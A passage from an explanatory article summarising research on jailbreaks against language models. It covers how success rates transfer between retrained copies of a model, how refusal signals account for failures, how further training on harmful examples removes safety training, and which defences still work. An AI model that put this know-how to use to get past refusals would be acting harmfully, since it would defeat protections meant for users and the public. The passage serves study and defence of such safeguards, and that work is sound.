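The link is also easy to remove. Further training on harmful examples returned the small Llama to its original behaviour about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training. The paper attributes this to the method changing little besides the two signals, which leaves an attacker little to reverse.

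### Same training, different weak points

All of this describes particular copies of particular models. Would another copy, trained the same way, fail on the same prompts?

Chang and colleagues built 150 models, each with about a billion weights. They ran pretraining three times on each of 25 collections of text, then gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They ran each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and compared how often each prompt got past refusal in different models.

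The correlation between two models from the same pretraining run was 0.984. For models from different runs on the *same* data it was only 0.811, barely more than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. When the researchers repeated one run with the same starting weights and the same order of data, the correlation between the copies was still only about 0.84. Tiny differences in how the hardware did its arithmetic were enough to make the copies diverge.

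A broadly effective jailbreak usually remains effective across models from different runs, but the ranking of jailbreaks changes. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run. However, the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on a model from another run only 27% of the time, compared with 67% when the models differed only in safety training.

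The automatic judge counted many refusals as answers. Correcting for this lowered the average rate at which prompts got through from 52.8% to 27.8%. The pattern held in a smaller set of responses that the researchers labelled by hand. Whether it holds in much larger models is unknown.

They also tested whether the refusal signal accounts for these differences. For each prompt, they set one model's refusal signal to the relative strength it had in a model from another run. In the first three pairs, this moved the pattern of failures about 48% of the way towards the other model's. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the pattern moved away from it instead. So this signal seems to account for about half of the difference between runs.

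The training data explained about half of the variation in how often models failed, but had little to do with which prompts they failed on. This suggests that overall rates of where inputs go can be predicted more reliably than where a particular input goes. If a developer removes refusal from a model and lists the requests it now answers, the list may be somewhat different after retraining.

The same problem arises when unlearning is judged against a retrained model. If retraining twice gives two different models, a single retrained model is only one sample of what a model that never saw the material looks like. The nearest-class test for image classifiers averaged over three retrained models, which helps, but many comparisons use only one.

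### Where a jailbreak differs from a removal

After a removal, the model handles the same request differently. A jailbreak also changes the request itself, so a change in the internal state can have two causes. When rewriting lowers the harm signal, the model may have failed to recognise a harmful request, or it may have correctly registered that the new wording is less harmful. The harmful answer shows that the prompt worked, but not which of these happened. Chowdhury and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the words of the request fixed and changing only what surrounds them. Rewriting and code obfuscation can't be studied that way because they work by changing the words.

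A jailbreak's effect also ends with the conversation. The next person who makes the same request without the jailbreak will probably get a refusal, whereas removing the model's handling of that request affects every user until someone retrains the model.

That difference affects which defences can work. During a jailbreak, the model's ability to refuse is still intact, and inserting the marker from *Any-Depth Alignment* can trigger a refusal partway through an answer. In a model that has lost its refusals, the marker would have little effect. A classifier that detects the harm signal could still work, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that their defence remained effective after further training, including training on harmful examples.
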